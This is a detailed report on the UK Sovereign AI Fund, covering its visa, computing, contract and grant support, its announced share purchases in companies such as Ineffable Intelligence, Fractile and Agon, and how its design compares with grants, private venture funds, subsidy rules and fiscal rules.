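A company in which the fund holds shares can claim for up to ten people until 31 March 2030. Some companies the fund has not invested in can claim for up to five, if they have already received computing time, a grant or a contract from the unit. The fund checks that these companies have strong ties to Britain, considering, for example, where the founders live and where the company expects to pay tax, and aims to decide within five working days.

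The table shows what a small company might pay to sponsor one Skilled Worker, based on the Home Office's fees at the start of 2026. In this example, the employee applies from abroad for a five-year visa and brings no family. The Home Office often raises its fees in April, so the cost later in the year was probably a little higher.

| Fee | Cost |
|---|---|
| Visa application | £1,519 |
| Certificate of sponsorship, which the employer issues for the job | £525 |
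| Health surcharge, for use of the NHS (5 × £1,035) | £5,175 |
| Immigration skills charge at the small-company rate (5 × £480) | £2,400 |
| Super-priority decision | £1,000 |
| **Total** | **£10,619** |

The one-day decision accounts for less than a tenth of the total, and ordinary fees make up the rest. For ten such employees, the total would be about £106,000. That sum is useful to a startup with £1 million in the bank but would make little difference to one that has just raised £10 million. Salaries would cost much more. Ten people on the £41,700 minimum earn £417,000 in a single year, and good AI researchers earn far more than the minimum.

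The UK government's *Visa Fees Reimbursement Scheme for Scale-Ups* also refunds visa fees, including those for employees' families, to growing companies in clean energy, life sciences and digital technology. A company cannot claim from both this scheme and the unit. The unit's main additions are a direct contact at the Home Office who can deal with delays, and an introduction to the Global Talent Taskforce, a government team that recruits leading researchers and founders from abroad. The contact could help a startup more than the refund if its chief scientist is stuck in another country.

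### Government contracts

Contracts under the R&D Procurement Scheme range from £250,000 to £10 million, according to the Sovereign AI Fund's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026). The fund expects most to be worth £1 million to £3 million. At £2 million each, the original £100 million would pay for 50 contracts, and the later £180 million would pay for 90.

The unit had first considered something smaller. Stotles' *Request for Information*, a spring notice in which the unit asked companies for their views, lists a value of £80 million and a maximum contract of £5 million. The unit may have added this £80 million when it went from £100 million to £180 million later in the year, but the matching amounts could be a coincidence.

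The scheme began with four competitions, each with a different public body as partner. The Department of Health and Social Care wants systems that automate routine work in the NHS, coordinate patients' care and help staff make decisions. The Ministry of Defence wants AI that soldiers and vehicles can use near the fighting, where they may have no connection to a data centre.

The competition on computing efficiency could benefit the unit's other startups, because it pays for hardware and software that make AIRR work better. DBIST runs the competition with the Scaling Inference Lab, part of the government research agency ARIA. The competition specifically invites work on combining different kinds of chip, which is what Callosum does, so Callosum could have the government as both a shareholder and a customer.

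The National Cyber Security Centre is the partner for the fourth competition, on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It wants a way for an organisation's head of security to judge or reduce the risks of using a particular agent. The rules give preference to solutions that many organisations could adopt, such as open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. A company that released its software as open source would probably have to earn its money from support or extra features.

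Young companies often cannot bid for public contracts because they lack the required turnover or savings. The fund removed those requirements and may pay part of a contract in advance if a company would otherwise run short of cash. Companies that win contracts own the intellectual property they create. In the spring notice, the unit planned to retain the government's right to use what it had paid for, but not to take a share of the income if the company sold it to others.

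Founders may value the customer more than the money, because a startup with a working system in a hospital can show it to other hospitals and to investors. But the contracts pay only for developing and testing a product, and the public body does not have to buy it afterwards. HM Treasury presented the scheme as opening up the billions that the state spends on products and services each year. To get any of that spending, a company that succeeds in its trial must still win an ordinary contract, where the usual requirements on turnover and track record may apply. The number of trials that lead to a larger order will be a better measure of the scheme than the number of contracts it awards.

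### Grants for datasets and laboratories

Some things AI companies need are too expensive for one startup, or would help its competitors equally. For instance, a large set of measurements showing how drugs attach to proteins could train dozens of companies' models, so each company has a reason to wait for another to pay for it. The Strategic Assets grants are meant to solve this problem. For now they cover datasets and automated laboratories, where robots carry out experiments with little human help.

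The Sovereign AI Fund's first round had £9 million in total and offered grants of £1 million to £9 million, so it could support between one and nine projects. Universities, charities and research organisations could apply as well as companies, and foreign organisations could join as partners if a British one led the project.

The grant can cover all the eligible costs of a dataset or laboratory if its creator will not make money from it and opens it to everyone on fair terms. If the creator will make money from it, the grant normally covers up to half. For a £6 million automated laboratory, a company would get up to £3 million and have to raise the rest privately. The fund can pay up to 70%, or £4.2 million, if the company shows that the project would not go ahead with less and that many others will be able to use the laboratory.

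The fund promised to screen a short first application within three working days. It then scored full applications on technical feasibility, impact, how the applicant would run the project, and value for money. A proposal needed at least four points out of five on each criterion, so a strong dataset with a weak plan for sharing it would fail. The investment committee then judged how well the proposals that passed fitted the unit's strategy and made the final decision. Applicants could expect an answer about a month after the deadline, which is quick for a public grant but much slower than the few days Wise described for an investment.

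The grants pay for building and testing an asset but not for running it. This could be a serious problem for a laboratory, which needs technicians, chemicals and repairs for years. The operator will have to charge users or find other funding, and if the charges are high, the small companies the grant was meant to help may not be able to afford them. A dataset is cheaper to maintain, although it can go out of date.

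The first round closed in June. The fund planned to open the larger programme later in 2026, but in early December its website still showed only the closed round.

### Which kinds of support require the fund to own shares

Most of what the unit offers is open to companies in which it has no stake.

| Support | Does the fund need to hold shares? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer time | No, but five of the first six recipients gave the fund a right of first refusal | First round closed |
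| Visa decisions within a working day | Yes, under the promise made at the launch | On offer |
| Visa costs for up to ten employees | Yes | Open |
| Visa costs for up to five employees | No, but the company must already have other support from the unit | Open |
| R&D contracts | No | Open |
| Strategic Assets grants | No, and the applicant need not be a company | First round closed |

A startup with plenty of private money could therefore win a £10 million contract and receive a million GPU hours without selling the fund any shares. If it did sell shares, it would get the fund's money and contacts, but under the published rules it would otherwise gain only help with five more visas and the promise of faster decisions. If the strongest companies take the government's computing time and contracts but raise their money elsewhere, the fund's main way of getting a stake in them will be the right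 of first refusal, and it will have to pay the market price.

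## Investing alongside the British Business Bank and private funds

By early December 2026 the fund had announced nine share purchases. At least eight were co-investments with private investors, meaning that both bought shares in the same round. The British Business Bank took part in two of those rounds, and the National Security Strategic Investment Fund (NSSIF), a government fund for technology with security uses, took part in another. Each investor pays for and owns its own shares, so the government can end up with two separate stakes in one company.

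The chip designer OLIX was the fifth company to sell shares to the fund, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026). Four more announcements followed in October and November. The fund may also own shares it has not announced.

The table shows the total each company raised from all its investors. The fund has not published how much it invested in any of the nine. A dash means there is no confirmed information.

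| Company and field | Announced in 2026 | Round | Valuation | Main private co-investors | Other state investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callosum: software that combines different chips | 16 April (round: 20 August) | $100m seed | Undisclosed | Atomico (lead), Plural, DCVC | None named |
| Ineffable Intelligence: AI that learns from its own experience | 27 April | $1.1bn seed | About $5.1bn, from press reports | Sequoia and Lightspeed (leads), NVIDIA, Google, Index | British Business Bank |
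| Isomorphic Labs: drug design | 12 May | $2.1bn Series B | – | Thrive Capital (lead), Alphabet, GV, CapitalG | MGX (Abu Dhabi), Temasek (Singapore) |
| CuspAI: new materials | 20 July | $450m Series B | $2.6bn | Kleiner Perkins and NEA (leads), Bezos Expeditions | Invest-NL (Netherlands), Temasek (Singapore) |
| OLIX: AI chips | 3 August | $312m Series B | $3.3bn | Fundomo, Arm, Hudson River Trading | None named |
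| Augur: security software | 14 October | – | – | – | – |
| Potential Sciences: chemistry for drug design | 5 November | "Eight-figure" seed | – | Twin Path Ventures, Nauta Capital, Blue Wire Capital | None named |
| Fractile: AI chips | 11 November | Over £500m ($720m) Series C | Over £5bn ($7bn) | Thrive Capital, Founders Fund, Lightspeed and Redpoint (leads) | British Business Bank |
| Agon: defence AI | 23 November | $70m Series A | $450m | Northzone, Lakestar, XYZ, Lux Capital | NSSIF |

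The seven rounds whose exact sizes are known raised about $4.85 billion (roughly £3.6 billion) in total. If the fund invested £10 million in each, the top of its usual range, it supplied about 2% of the money. Such a small share raises the question of whether these companies needed public investment at all.

Isomorphic Labs (2026), an Alphabet company, raised the most. Bloomberg's *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026) reported that its new investors included MGX and Temasek, which belong to foreign governments. Temasek was also an existing shareholder in CuspAI and invested again in July, according to Tech.eu's *Jeff Bezos and Sovereign AI back CuspAI in $450M raise* (2026). UKTN's *CuspAI raises £334m and launches AI Materials Foundry* (2026) also lists the Dutch state investor Invest-NL. Other governments are therefore investing in the same British companies,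 probably in larger amounts than the fund. The figures for OLIX come from *OLIX Raises $312 Million at a $3.3 Billion Valuation* (2026) by Cooley, the company's law firm. The venture firm Phoenix Court had invested in both OLIX and CuspAI before the fund did.

Callosum appears with two dates because the fund announced its investment in April and the company's lead investor announced the full round in August. The August round may include the shares the fund bought in April, or the fund may have invested twice. Bloomberg called the fund's investment "significant", according to *Callosum Raises a $100 Million Seed Led by Atomico* (2026), but gave no amount.

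In two of the autumn deals, the fund bought shares and also provided supercomputer time. Augur's software looks for unusual behaviour in public places and follows an incident from one camera to the next. Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in security start-up Augur* reported that the fund gave the company time on Isambard-AI to train on larger sets of footage. Potential Sciences uses the laws of physics, rather than laboratory results, to calculate how molecules behave. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026) described the company's fundraising as "eight-figure", or at least 10 million. If the round was near the bottom of that range, one of the fund's larger investments could have provided most of the money.

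### How the British Business Bank invests

The British Business Bank, which the government set up in 2014 and wholly owns, mostly invests venture capital through private firms. For example, it put £50 million into a fund run by the London firm SuperSeed, as National Technology News reported in *British Business Bank invests £50m in AI startup fund*. SuperSeed will choose the companies. Travers Smith saw this as the main difference between the bank and the Sovereign AI Fund, which picks companies itself and takes the risk of picking badly.

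The British Business Bank also increasingly buys shares in companies directly. In mid-2026 it said that it expected to put about £2 billion a year into British venture capital, including about £400 million directly into companies. It invested £188 million directly in the financial year 2025–26, up from £75 million the year before. Its first investment in a company is usually £10 million to £40 million, and it may invest up to £75 million in one company over time. It recently invested £25 million in the self-driving car company Wayve, as part of a $1.2 billion Series D round (UK Private Capital, 2026).

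The Bank has tended to invest directly in companies at a later stage than it does through funds. It told the UK Parliament that it backed funds that invest from pre-seed to Series B, then bought shares in companies that had come through those funds, "so that we know what they are and who they are". Leandros Kalisperas, its chief investment officer, says in ICAEW's *A busier business bank* that Britain's funding shortage is at Series C and beyond.

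The Sovereign AI Fund invests up to about £10 million in young companies, and the Bank can invest £10 million or more when they grow. A company that outgrew the fund could therefore go to the Bank next, although the Bank would not have to invest. Their two joint deals did not follow this sequence. The Bank joined the fund in a seed round, and the fund joined the Bank in a Series C.

### Ineffable Intelligence

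The government announced the investment in Ineffable Intelligence on 27 April 2026, eleven days after it launched the unit. The company's founder, David Silver, is a professor at University College London and used to lead reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, receives a score for the results and gradually changes its behaviour to score higher. Silver's work on the method helped produce AlphaGo, which beat leading human players at the board game Go. Ineffable wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers new knowledge from its own experience instead of learning from what people have written.

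Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion, which UKTN's *Ineffable Intelligence secures £814m seed round* (2026) converted to £814 million. This was the largest seed round in European history. The American venture firms Sequoia and Lightspeed led it, according to Crowdfund Insider's *UK based Ineffable Intelligence receives $1.1 billion seed round* (2026). The website AI Tech Connect, citing CNBC and TechCrunch, put the company's value at about $5.1 billion and noted that it had no product.

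The British Business Bank invested $20 million (about £15 million) in Ineffable, which was 1.8% of the round and would buy about 0.4% of the company at the reported valuation. The UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* says the fund's investment was additional, but withholds the amount as "commercially sensitive". That reason is not very convincing, because the bank is also a public investor and published its own figure. If the fund paid £10 million, the two would together own about 0.7% of Ineffable.

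The Bank and the fund appear to have made separate decisions. The Bank invested through a commercial subsidiary, British Patient Capital, which has no role in the fund's approval process. But the Bank said it had worked with the fund on the investment, and the law firm Ashurst advised both.

Neither the British Business Bank nor the Sovereign AI fund has published its terms. Investors in the same round normally buy the same kind of share at the same price, so both probably paid what Sequoia paid. Their other rights may differ from Sequoia's, since a lead investor often gets a board seat and an investor with a fraction of 1% usually does not. Using the same lawyers would have made it easier for the Bank and the fund to ask for identical rights. Having two public investors does not make it more certain that the price was fair, because both answer to the government.

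The two bodies also gave similar reasons for investing. George Mills, an investment director at the Bank, spoke of helping "strategically important businesses to scale and stay in the UK". Joséphine Kant of the fund said that Ineffable "is being built in the UK - and that matters". They differ most clearly in how much they can invest. The Bank's $20 million was an ordinary amount for one of its direct investments, even though Ineffable was only at the seed stage.

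### Fractile

Fractile, which has offices in London and Bristol, designs chips for inference, the work a trained AI model does when it answers a question. Inference is often slow because a chip has to keep fetching the model's data from separate memory. Fractile's design stacks custom memory inside the chip package, which the company hopes will let it beat NVIDIA's chips, according to *London's Fractile raises $720M for memory-first AI chips and hits $7B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026).

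On 11 November 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that the fund and the Bank had joined Fractile's Series C round, which raised more than £500 million and valued the company at more than £5 billion. EconoTimes' *UK Public Funds Back Fractile in AI Chip Round Above £500 Million* (2026) reported consistent dollar figures of $720 million and $7 billion. Four American venture firms led the round. The other investors included BlackRock and Balderton, where James Wise worked when the government appointed him the unit's chair, so the deal raises a possible conflict of interest.

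Fractile's valuation had risen quickly. In May, the company raised about $220 million at a valuation of roughly $1 billion, according to *Fractile Raised $720 Million in a Series C* (2026). By November, it had still not sold a chip. It planned to launch its first in 2027 and increase production in the second half of that year.

The fund's payment is undisclosed, but £10 million, for example, would have bought about 0.2% of Fractile. If two more rounds each diluted that stake by 20%, Fractile would have to sell for about £7.8 billion for the fund to recover its £10 million. If the $1 billion valuation in May included the new money, shares bought then had risen to about 6.3 times their price by November, so a £10 million stake would have been worth £63 million on paper. That rise was uncertain in May, but early-stage funds exist to take that kind of risk.

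Shortly before the announcement, Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in AI chip start-up Fractile* cited a Telegraph story that the fund would invest far more, "hundreds of millions of pounds". The story was nearly right about the size of the round, so its source probably knew something about the deal. But even £200 million would have been well over a third of the round and about 20 times the most the fund usually invests.

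A £200 million investment would also have used up most of the money the fund probably has for shares. The Cabinet Office later said that the October Budget had given the fund an extra £140 million. That equals the £60 million for direct investment plus the £80 million increase in the contracts scheme, so the extra money for contracts was probably new. On that basis the fund has up to £278 million for shares, and £200 million is 72% of that. The Telegraph's figure is more likely to be the size of the whole round, or to reflect a misunderstanding of the fund's part in it.

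### Whether the fund still invests early

In October 2026, Sovereign AI's *Backing British AI Startups* offered founders "Early-stage equity investment of up to £10M". Fractile, at Series C and worth more than £5 billion, does not easily fit that description. But government press releases had referred to "early and growth-stage" companies since April, so the government can say that Fractile was always within the rules.

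It has not explained specifically why the fund should join such a late round. Kant said Fractile could "compete with the very best globally", and ministers said Britain needed to make more of its own AI technology and depend less on foreign supply chains. Those reasons for wanting Fractile to succeed would apply at any stage. Kalisperas, speaking for the Bank, called this a "critical stage of growth", which fits the Bank's role better than the fund's.

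Judged by its products, Fractile is arguably still an early-stage company, despite having reached Series C. A software company at that stage usually has plenty of customers, but a chip designer may spend hundreds of millions of pounds before it sells anything. Investors had nevertheless already valued Fractile as if it were likely to succeed, so its price was higher than an early-stage company's.

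Fractile is one of several expensive companies in the portfolio. In May the UK government's press release *Government's Sovereign AI invests in British-founded AI company* described the fund as investing in "promising early-stage AI companies", but the release was about Isomorphic Labs, which raised $2.1 billion that day. At the published valuations, £10 million would buy about 0.5% of CuspAI, 0.4% of OLIX and 0.3% of Ineffable.

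The fund may have other reasons to want even a tiny stake. The visa scheme sets no minimum, so any stake entitles a company to the larger refund. A shareholding may also give officials a closer relationship with a company the government considers important. These benefits could justify an investment that makes little financial sense, but they are hard to measure, and the government has not said how much it would pay for them.

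### Agon and the National Security Strategic Investment Fund

The government set up NSSIF with the British Business Bank in 2018. NSSIF invests in "dual-use" technologies, such as satellite imaging, which have both civilian and military or security uses. Its first joint investment with the Sovereign AI Fund was in Agon, a London company that the former British Army officer Tristam Constant founded with Junaid Hussain.

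Agon is building what the Cabinet Office called a "virtual battlefield". Armed forces often have to test AI systems outdoors with real equipment, which is slow and expensive. In Agon's simulations, a developer could check thousands of times whether a system still recognises an incoming drone, or what it does when an enemy jams its communications.

Agon raised $70 million at a valuation of $450 million. *Sovereign AI Fund and NSSIF make first joint deal* (Wraight, 2026) reported that the government had not disclosed how much public money was in the round. If the Sovereign AI Fund invested £10 million, it supplied nearly a fifth of the money and owns about 3% of Agon. That stake would be around 15 times the share of Fractile that the same amount could buy, and Agon is much closer than Fractile to the fund's stated purpose.

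NSSIF and the Sovereign AI Fund divide their work by subject rather than by a company's age or size. NSSIF looks for technology that matters to national security, whether or not it uses AI. The Sovereign AI Fund invests only in AI companies and wants them to become large businesses. An AI company with military customers can interest both, but NSSIF has to judge its value to national security and the Sovereign AI Fund its potential to grow. Both invested in Agon, probably at the same price per share, as investors in a single round usually do. The government has not said whether they assessed the company separately or shared the work.

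## How the design differs from a grant and from a private venture fund

When the unit buys shares, it works much more like a private venture fund than a grant agency. It differs from a private fund mainly in where its money comes from and what its staff stand to gain. The table compares its share purchases with a typical Innovate UK grant and a typical private fund.

| | Innovate UK grant | Private venture fund | Sovereign AI Fund |
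|---|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Taxpayers | Pension funds, charities, wealthy families and other outside investors | Taxpayers |
| Who selects | Assessors score written applications and Innovate UK decides | The fund's partners | The fund's investment committee, or in rare cases the board of BTI |
| Speed | Usually a few months | Days to months | Four days in the one case Wise described |
| What the company gives up | No shares, but time spent on reporting | Shares, and often a veto over some decisions | Shares, on the terms a private investor would get |
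| Who bears a loss | Taxpayers | The outside investors | Taxpayers |
| Who keeps a gain | The company's shareholders | The outside investors, after the managers' cut | Taxpayers |
| Conditions | Spend the money on the approved project | Mostly financial | Mostly financial, plus a presence in Britain |
| After the first payment | More instalments, then nothing | Advice, perhaps more money, and a sale within about ten years | Introductions and perhaps more money, with no fixed date for a sale |

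A company with an Innovate UK grant normally spends its own money first, reports its costs every three months and gets back an agreed percentage. The limit for a small company is typically 70% for early research and 45% for work on a product close to the market, so the company needs another source of money before it can use the grant. It also has to carry out the project it described, or ask permission to change it. A company that raises money by selling shares can usually spend it as it likes, including on a second idea if the first one fails.

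The fund also chooses companies much as a private investor would, without a formal competition. Tech.eu reported at the launch that some venture capitalists doubted a government body could work like this and expected the fund to be bureaucratic and slow. The small size of the fund's purchases helps it avoid this. DSIT (2026) said in its annual report that its main investment committee examined new projects worth more than £40 million, four times the most the fund usually pays.

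In April, the law firm Bristows noted in *State capital meets supercomputing* that other countries' national funds often ask companies to keep their research at home, and that the British fund's terms were still unclear. Travers Smith found no requirement to stay in Britain. A company does need a "meaningful" British presence to qualify for support, but Wraight reported that its founders, leadership, operating headquarters or a large share of its staff can provide this.

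### How a private venture fund is built

A private venture fund is usually a limited partnership. Outside investors, called limited partners, promise a fixed sum, and a management firm decides how to invest it. The manager asks for the money in stages as it finds companies to back, mostly in the first three to five years. It spends the rest of the fund's life supporting those companies and selling its shares in them. Most funds last about ten years and can be extended by a year or two if some shares are hard to sell.

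The manager typically charges a yearly fee of about 2% of the promised money and takes about 20% of any profit, a share known as "carry". Suppose the limited partners promise £200 million and pay the full fee for ten years. The fees total £40 million, which leaves £160 million for buying shares. If the fund sells those shares for £500 million, the profit is £300 million on the original £200 million. The manager takes £60 million of that profit, and the limited partners receive £440 million, or 2.2 times what they paid in.

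If the shares sell for only £150 million, the limited partners lose £50 million. The manager gets no carry but keeps the £40 million in fees. It therefore gains a lot from a big success and loses much less from a failure, which encourages it to take risks. It still has reasons to be careful, because the manager's own partners normally have some of their money in the fund, and a manager with poor results will struggle to raise another one.

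The manager also has a duty to invest for the benefit of the limited partners. If it turned down a high offer from an American buyer because it wanted the company to stay British, it could breach that duty, unless the limited partners had agreed to such a policy in advance.

### How the unit pays its investors and judges their results

The unit has announced no equivalent of carry, the share of profits that a private fund's managers receive. It sought a managing partner "motivated by public service" in an advertisement that mentioned neither a salary nor a share of profits. The role included discretion over a "multi-million pound operating budget", which covers the kind of costs that a private manager pays from its fee.

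If the staff receive only salaries, taxpayers keep the £60 million that the manager took in the example above. But a salaried investor gains little from finding the next Arm and may have to explain a failure to Parliament. This gives staff a reason to prefer safe companies, which tends to lower a venture fund's returns. Michael Gaffney, the unit's spokesperson, seemed aware of the problem when telling EMEA Finance that the unit was "here to take risks". Whether the staff do so will depend partly on how ministers react to the first company that collapses.

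Ministers have not set the fund a target return, but general Treasury policy provides a minimum. Since 2024, the Treasury has expected government investments as a group to earn at least as much as the government pays to borrow. The Treasury's discount rates, which it bases on government bond yields, roughly indicate that cost. For its 2025–26 accounts, DSIT used 4.22% a year for costs due in five to ten years and 5.11% for later ones. The government's borrowing costs are probably higher now, since the Treasury reported in October that the conflict in the Middle East had pushed them up across the G7.

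If government borrowing costs 5% a year, the £278 million that the fund probably has for shares would need to grow to about £450 million in ten years to cover the cost of borrowing it. Private venture investors often hope to triple their money, which would mean about £830 million. The fund could make much less than that and still leave taxpayers better off.

A private fund manager answers to investors, while DSIT's (2026) statement on accountability made the department's most senior official personally answerable to Parliament for its shareholdings and for "regularity, propriety, and value for money". After the break-up of DSIT, this duty should pass to the senior official of whichever department holds the shares. Value for money is a looser standard than maximum profit, so the fund has more freedom than a private manager, but it is also harder to judge whether the fund has failed.

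### The fund's yearly budget

Limited partners in a private venture fund commit their money for the fund's whole life. The Sovereign AI Fund has a four-year plan, but Parliament approves its money one year at a time. DSIT's budget memorandum for 2026–27 includes a £150.3 million increase for one part of the department, mainly to expand AIRR and pay for Sovereign AI, including its share purchases. The memorandum does not give separate figures for the two.

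The tables in DSIT's annual report include a line for arm's-length bodies through which the government acts as a shareholder. In 2025–26 this line showed net income of £9.8 million, which rounds to the £10 million that the report gives elsewhere for BTI, the government company that buys the fund's shares. The line therefore seems to cover BTI alone. DSIT planned £60 million of capital spending under this line for 2026–27.

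DSIT published its plan in July, so this £60 million is separate from the £60 million the Chancellor announced in October. The lower estimate of the fund's original money for shares is £218 million over four years, or about £55 million a year. That is close to £60 million, which makes the lower estimate more likely. If the fund has kept to £60 million so far, its nine announced purchases averaged no more than £6.7 million. Some of the money may be for other investments, though, because the government's page *British Technology Investments Ltd* describes BTI as investing through NSSIF, the national security fund.

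Yearly budgets make it harder to save money for later funding rounds. A private venture fund often reserves between a third and a half of its money for them. A government department normally loses whatever it has not spent by 31 March, though the Treasury sometimes lets it carry some forward, as it did for DSIT's broadband programme into 2026–27.

DSIT probably could not get around the rule by moving the money into BTI before the deadline. It included BTI's spending in its own accounts, so the transfer would not count as spending until BTI bought something. The fund can still plan second investments from future years' budgets, but a new government could cut those budgets. A private manager can be more confident of having the money later, because its limited partners have signed contracts to pay.

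### What happens to the proceeds

A private fund returns the proceeds to its limited partners when it sells its shares, and it eventually closes. The Sovereign AI Fund has no closing date, so it could hold a stake for 20 years if a company needed that long. But a minister short of money could also decide to sell early.

The government has not announced whether the fund may reinvest what it makes. Gaffney promised a return for the Exchequer, which suggests that the money would go to the Treasury. Under the usual rules, a department can keep income up to a limit approved by the Treasury and Parliament, and hands over the rest. If the fund sold a stake for £50 million in 2034, for example, and kept the proceeds, it could make ten new investments of £5 million. If the money went to the Treasury, the fund would need a new budget to make those investments.

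Companies House's *British Technology Investments Limited* lists BTI as a company limited by guarantee with no share capital, incorporated in September 2019. The government therefore cannot fund BTI by buying shares or take money out through ordinary dividends. It has to use other means, such as grants or loans, whose terms may determine who gets the profits.

BTI's existing investments show that profits can appear in the accounts long before any cash arrives. BTI made a net gain of £24 million in 2025–26, according to DSIT. In the same year, the value of the private-company shares held by BTI, UKRI and the Nesta Trust, an innovation endowment, rose from £64 million to £90 million. Much of BTI's gain therefore probably came from a rise in the estimated value of shares it still owned. If a new funding round doubles the price of an AI startup's shares, BTI can report a profit on the shares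 it holds, but the government cannot spend that profit until BTI sells them.

### When support counts as a subsidy

The Subsidy Control Act 2022 limits how public bodies in Britain can help businesses. Support is a subsidy if it meets four conditions:

- it comes from public resources
- it gives a business an economic advantage
- it favours some businesses over others
- it could affect competition, trade or investment.

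A share purchase on market terms does not meet the second condition, because the company could have got the same deal from a private investor.

The test is whether an investor who cared only about profit would have accepted the deal. Private co-investors are the usual evidence, but if the fund supplied most of a round, it would need more, such as an independent valuation or the prices of similar companies. The fund's wider aims do not count. If a chip company's shares were worth £5 million and the fund paid £7 million because Britain needed chip designers, the extra £2 million would be a subsidy.

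The unit's published rules suggest that its types of support fall into different categories.

| Support | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Not a subsidy | The fund pays the market price |
| Supercomputer time | Subsidy | It is free and can be worth £1.5 million to £3 million |
| Visa costs | Subsidy, but a small one | The total for ten employees is about £106,000 |
| R&D contracts | Not a subsidy if the price is fair | The government is buying something, through an open competition |
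| Grant for a dataset its creator will sell | Subsidy | The public pays part of a business's costs |
| Grant for a dataset its creator will share without profit | Probably not a subsidy | The creator is not acting as a business |

The last two rows would explain why the Strategic Assets grants are more generous to projects that will not make money. Supercomputer time is the clearest subsidy, as AIRR's rules imply. It is probably still a subsidy despite the right of first refusal, unless the unit can show that the right is worth as much as the computing time.

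A public body can legally give a subsidy, but it has to show, among other things, that the support addresses a real problem, is no larger than necessary and changes what the company does. A competitor can challenge the decision at the Competition Appeal Tribunal, which can order the company to pay the money back. A business can receive up to £315,000 over three years under simpler rules, which would cover ten visas but not a large allocation of GPU hours.

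Public bodies must also publish most subsidies above £100,000 in an online database. The unit should therefore have to disclose the value of £1.5 million of free computing, but it can keep a £10 million share purchase secret because the purchase is not a subsidy.

### How shares and grants affect the government's debt

Britain's fiscal rules give governments another reason to prefer shares. Since October 2024, the rules' main measure of debt has been public sector net financial liabilities, or net financial debt, which is everything the state owes minus its financial assets, including shares and student loans. The "investment rule" requires net financial debt to be falling relative to the size of the economy by 2029–30. In the 2026 Budget, HM Treasury said that the government "continues to meet" its fiscal rules, which suggests that the new Chancellor has kept the same measure.

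If the government borrows £10 million and spends it on grants, net financial debt rises by £10 million. If it buys shares instead, net financial debt stays the same, because the £10 million of shares offsets the borrowing. The older measure, public sector net debt, subtracted only assets that the government could quickly turn into cash. Startup shares did not qualify, so buying them raised debt by as much as a grant.

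Buying shares also does not add to the yearly deficit if the government can expect a proper return on them, because statisticians treat the purchase as an exchange of cash for something of equal value. If the government knowingly overpaid, statisticians could count the excess as a grant.

The advantage disappears if the shares lose their value, because the loss generally raises net financial debt as a grant would have, but later. DSIT's largest technology investment, for example, has lost much of its value. DSIT paid £374 million for a stake in the satellite company OneWeb in 2020–21, exchanged it for shares in the French company Eutelsat when the two merged, and invested another £143 million in 2025. In March 2026 it valued the stake at £174.6 million, about a third of the £517 million it had paid. That valuation mainly reflects DSIT's share of the company's losses, so the stake's stock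 market price may be different.

These rules probably had little influence on the design of the Sovereign AI Fund, because the sums are too small. According to HM Treasury, the government was on course to meet the investment rule in 2029–30 with £24 billion to spare. Giving away the fund's £278 million as grants would use up about 1.2% of that margin. The rules matter more for the British Business Bank, which expects to invest about £2 billion a year. Even under these rules, ministers have to fit share purchases within a department's capital budget.

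### One startup under each model

Suppose a startup needs £5 million and would be worth £25 million with that money in the bank. It could raise the money in three ways.

- **Grant:** Innovate UK pays half the cost, £2.5 million, and a private venture fund buys 10% of the company for the other £2.5 million.
- **Private fund:** A private venture fund buys 20% of the company for £5 million.
- **Sovereign AI Fund:** The government's fund and a private fund each buy 10% for £2.5 million, on the same terms.

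Whichever it chooses, the company later issues new shares that give other investors a quarter of the business, so a 10% stake shrinks to 7.5% and a 20% stake to 15%. All shares have equal rights. Eight years after the first investment, the company either fails, leaving its shareholders nothing, or sells for £500 million.

| | Grant | Private fund | Sovereign AI Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If the company fails** | | | |
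| Government loses | £2.5m | £0 | £2.5m |
| First private investor loses | £2.5m | £5m | £2.5m |
| **If it sells for £500m** | | | |
| Government receives | £0 | £0 | £37.5m |
| First private investor receives | £37.5m | £75m | £37.5m |
| Later investors receive | £125m | £125m | £125m |
| Founders and staff receive | £337.5m | £300m | £300m |

If the company fails, the government loses its £2.5 million whether it gave a grant or bought shares, although in practice, investors sometimes recover a little by selling the company's software or equipment. If the company succeeds, the government's £37.5 million comes entirely from the founders and staff, who would have kept it under a grant. A founder who is confident of success should therefore prefer the grant, even though it involves more paperwork.

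Tax narrows the gap. If the founders and staff paid 24% tax on their extra £37.5 million under the grant, the government would collect £9 million. It would also collect tax on the company's profits and wages under all three models, as long as the company stayed in Britain.

Ignoring fees, £70 million of the private fund's £75 million is profit. A 20% carry would give the managers £14 million of that profit if the fund as a whole did well enough, and the rest of the £75 million would go to the limited partners. The Sovereign AI Fund would pay no carry on its £37.5 million, unless the unit has an unannounced bonus scheme.

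One sale like this could pay for several failures. At 5% a year, borrowing £2.5 million for eight years costs about £1.2 million in interest, so each investment has to bring in about £3.7 million to break even. The £37.5 million would cover ten investments, so the fund could lose everything on the other nine and still roughly break even, before paying its staff.

If the unit also gave the startup 500,000 GPU hours of free supercomputer time, worth perhaps £1 million, the government would be risking £3.5 million but would still own only 7.5% of the company at the sale. Ignoring interest, it would earn back the extra £1 million only if the computing time raised the sale price by about £13 million.

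## The objection that private investors would have paid anyway

In the example of the £5 million startup, a private fund was willing to supply the whole sum. When the Sovereign AI Fund supplied half, the startup raised no more money than it would have otherwise, and the private fund had £2.5 million left to invest elsewhere. The government had bought shares without changing what the company could do. Economists call the extent to which public money causes things that would not otherwise have happened "additionality". When public money replaces private money, they call it "crowding out".

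Good AI startups rarely struggle to find private investors. According to Sovereign AI, venture funding for AI in Britain doubled to $7.9 billion in 2025. Critics can therefore argue that Britain gains little from the fund's investments. If the fund joins a round that private investors are already keen to fill, the company does not need its money. If it backs companies those investors have turned down, it will probably end up with a weak portfolio.

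The fund's record so far looks more like the first case, because it probably supplied only about 2% of the money in the rounds it joined.

The fund's promise to invest on market terms makes the objection harder to answer. Private co-investors are its best evidence that it pays a fair price and is not subsidising the company, but their willingness to buy also suggests that the company could have managed without the government. The fund can sometimes show both that its price was fair and that its money was needed, for example if a startup needs £20 million and private investors will buy only £15 million of shares at a fair price.

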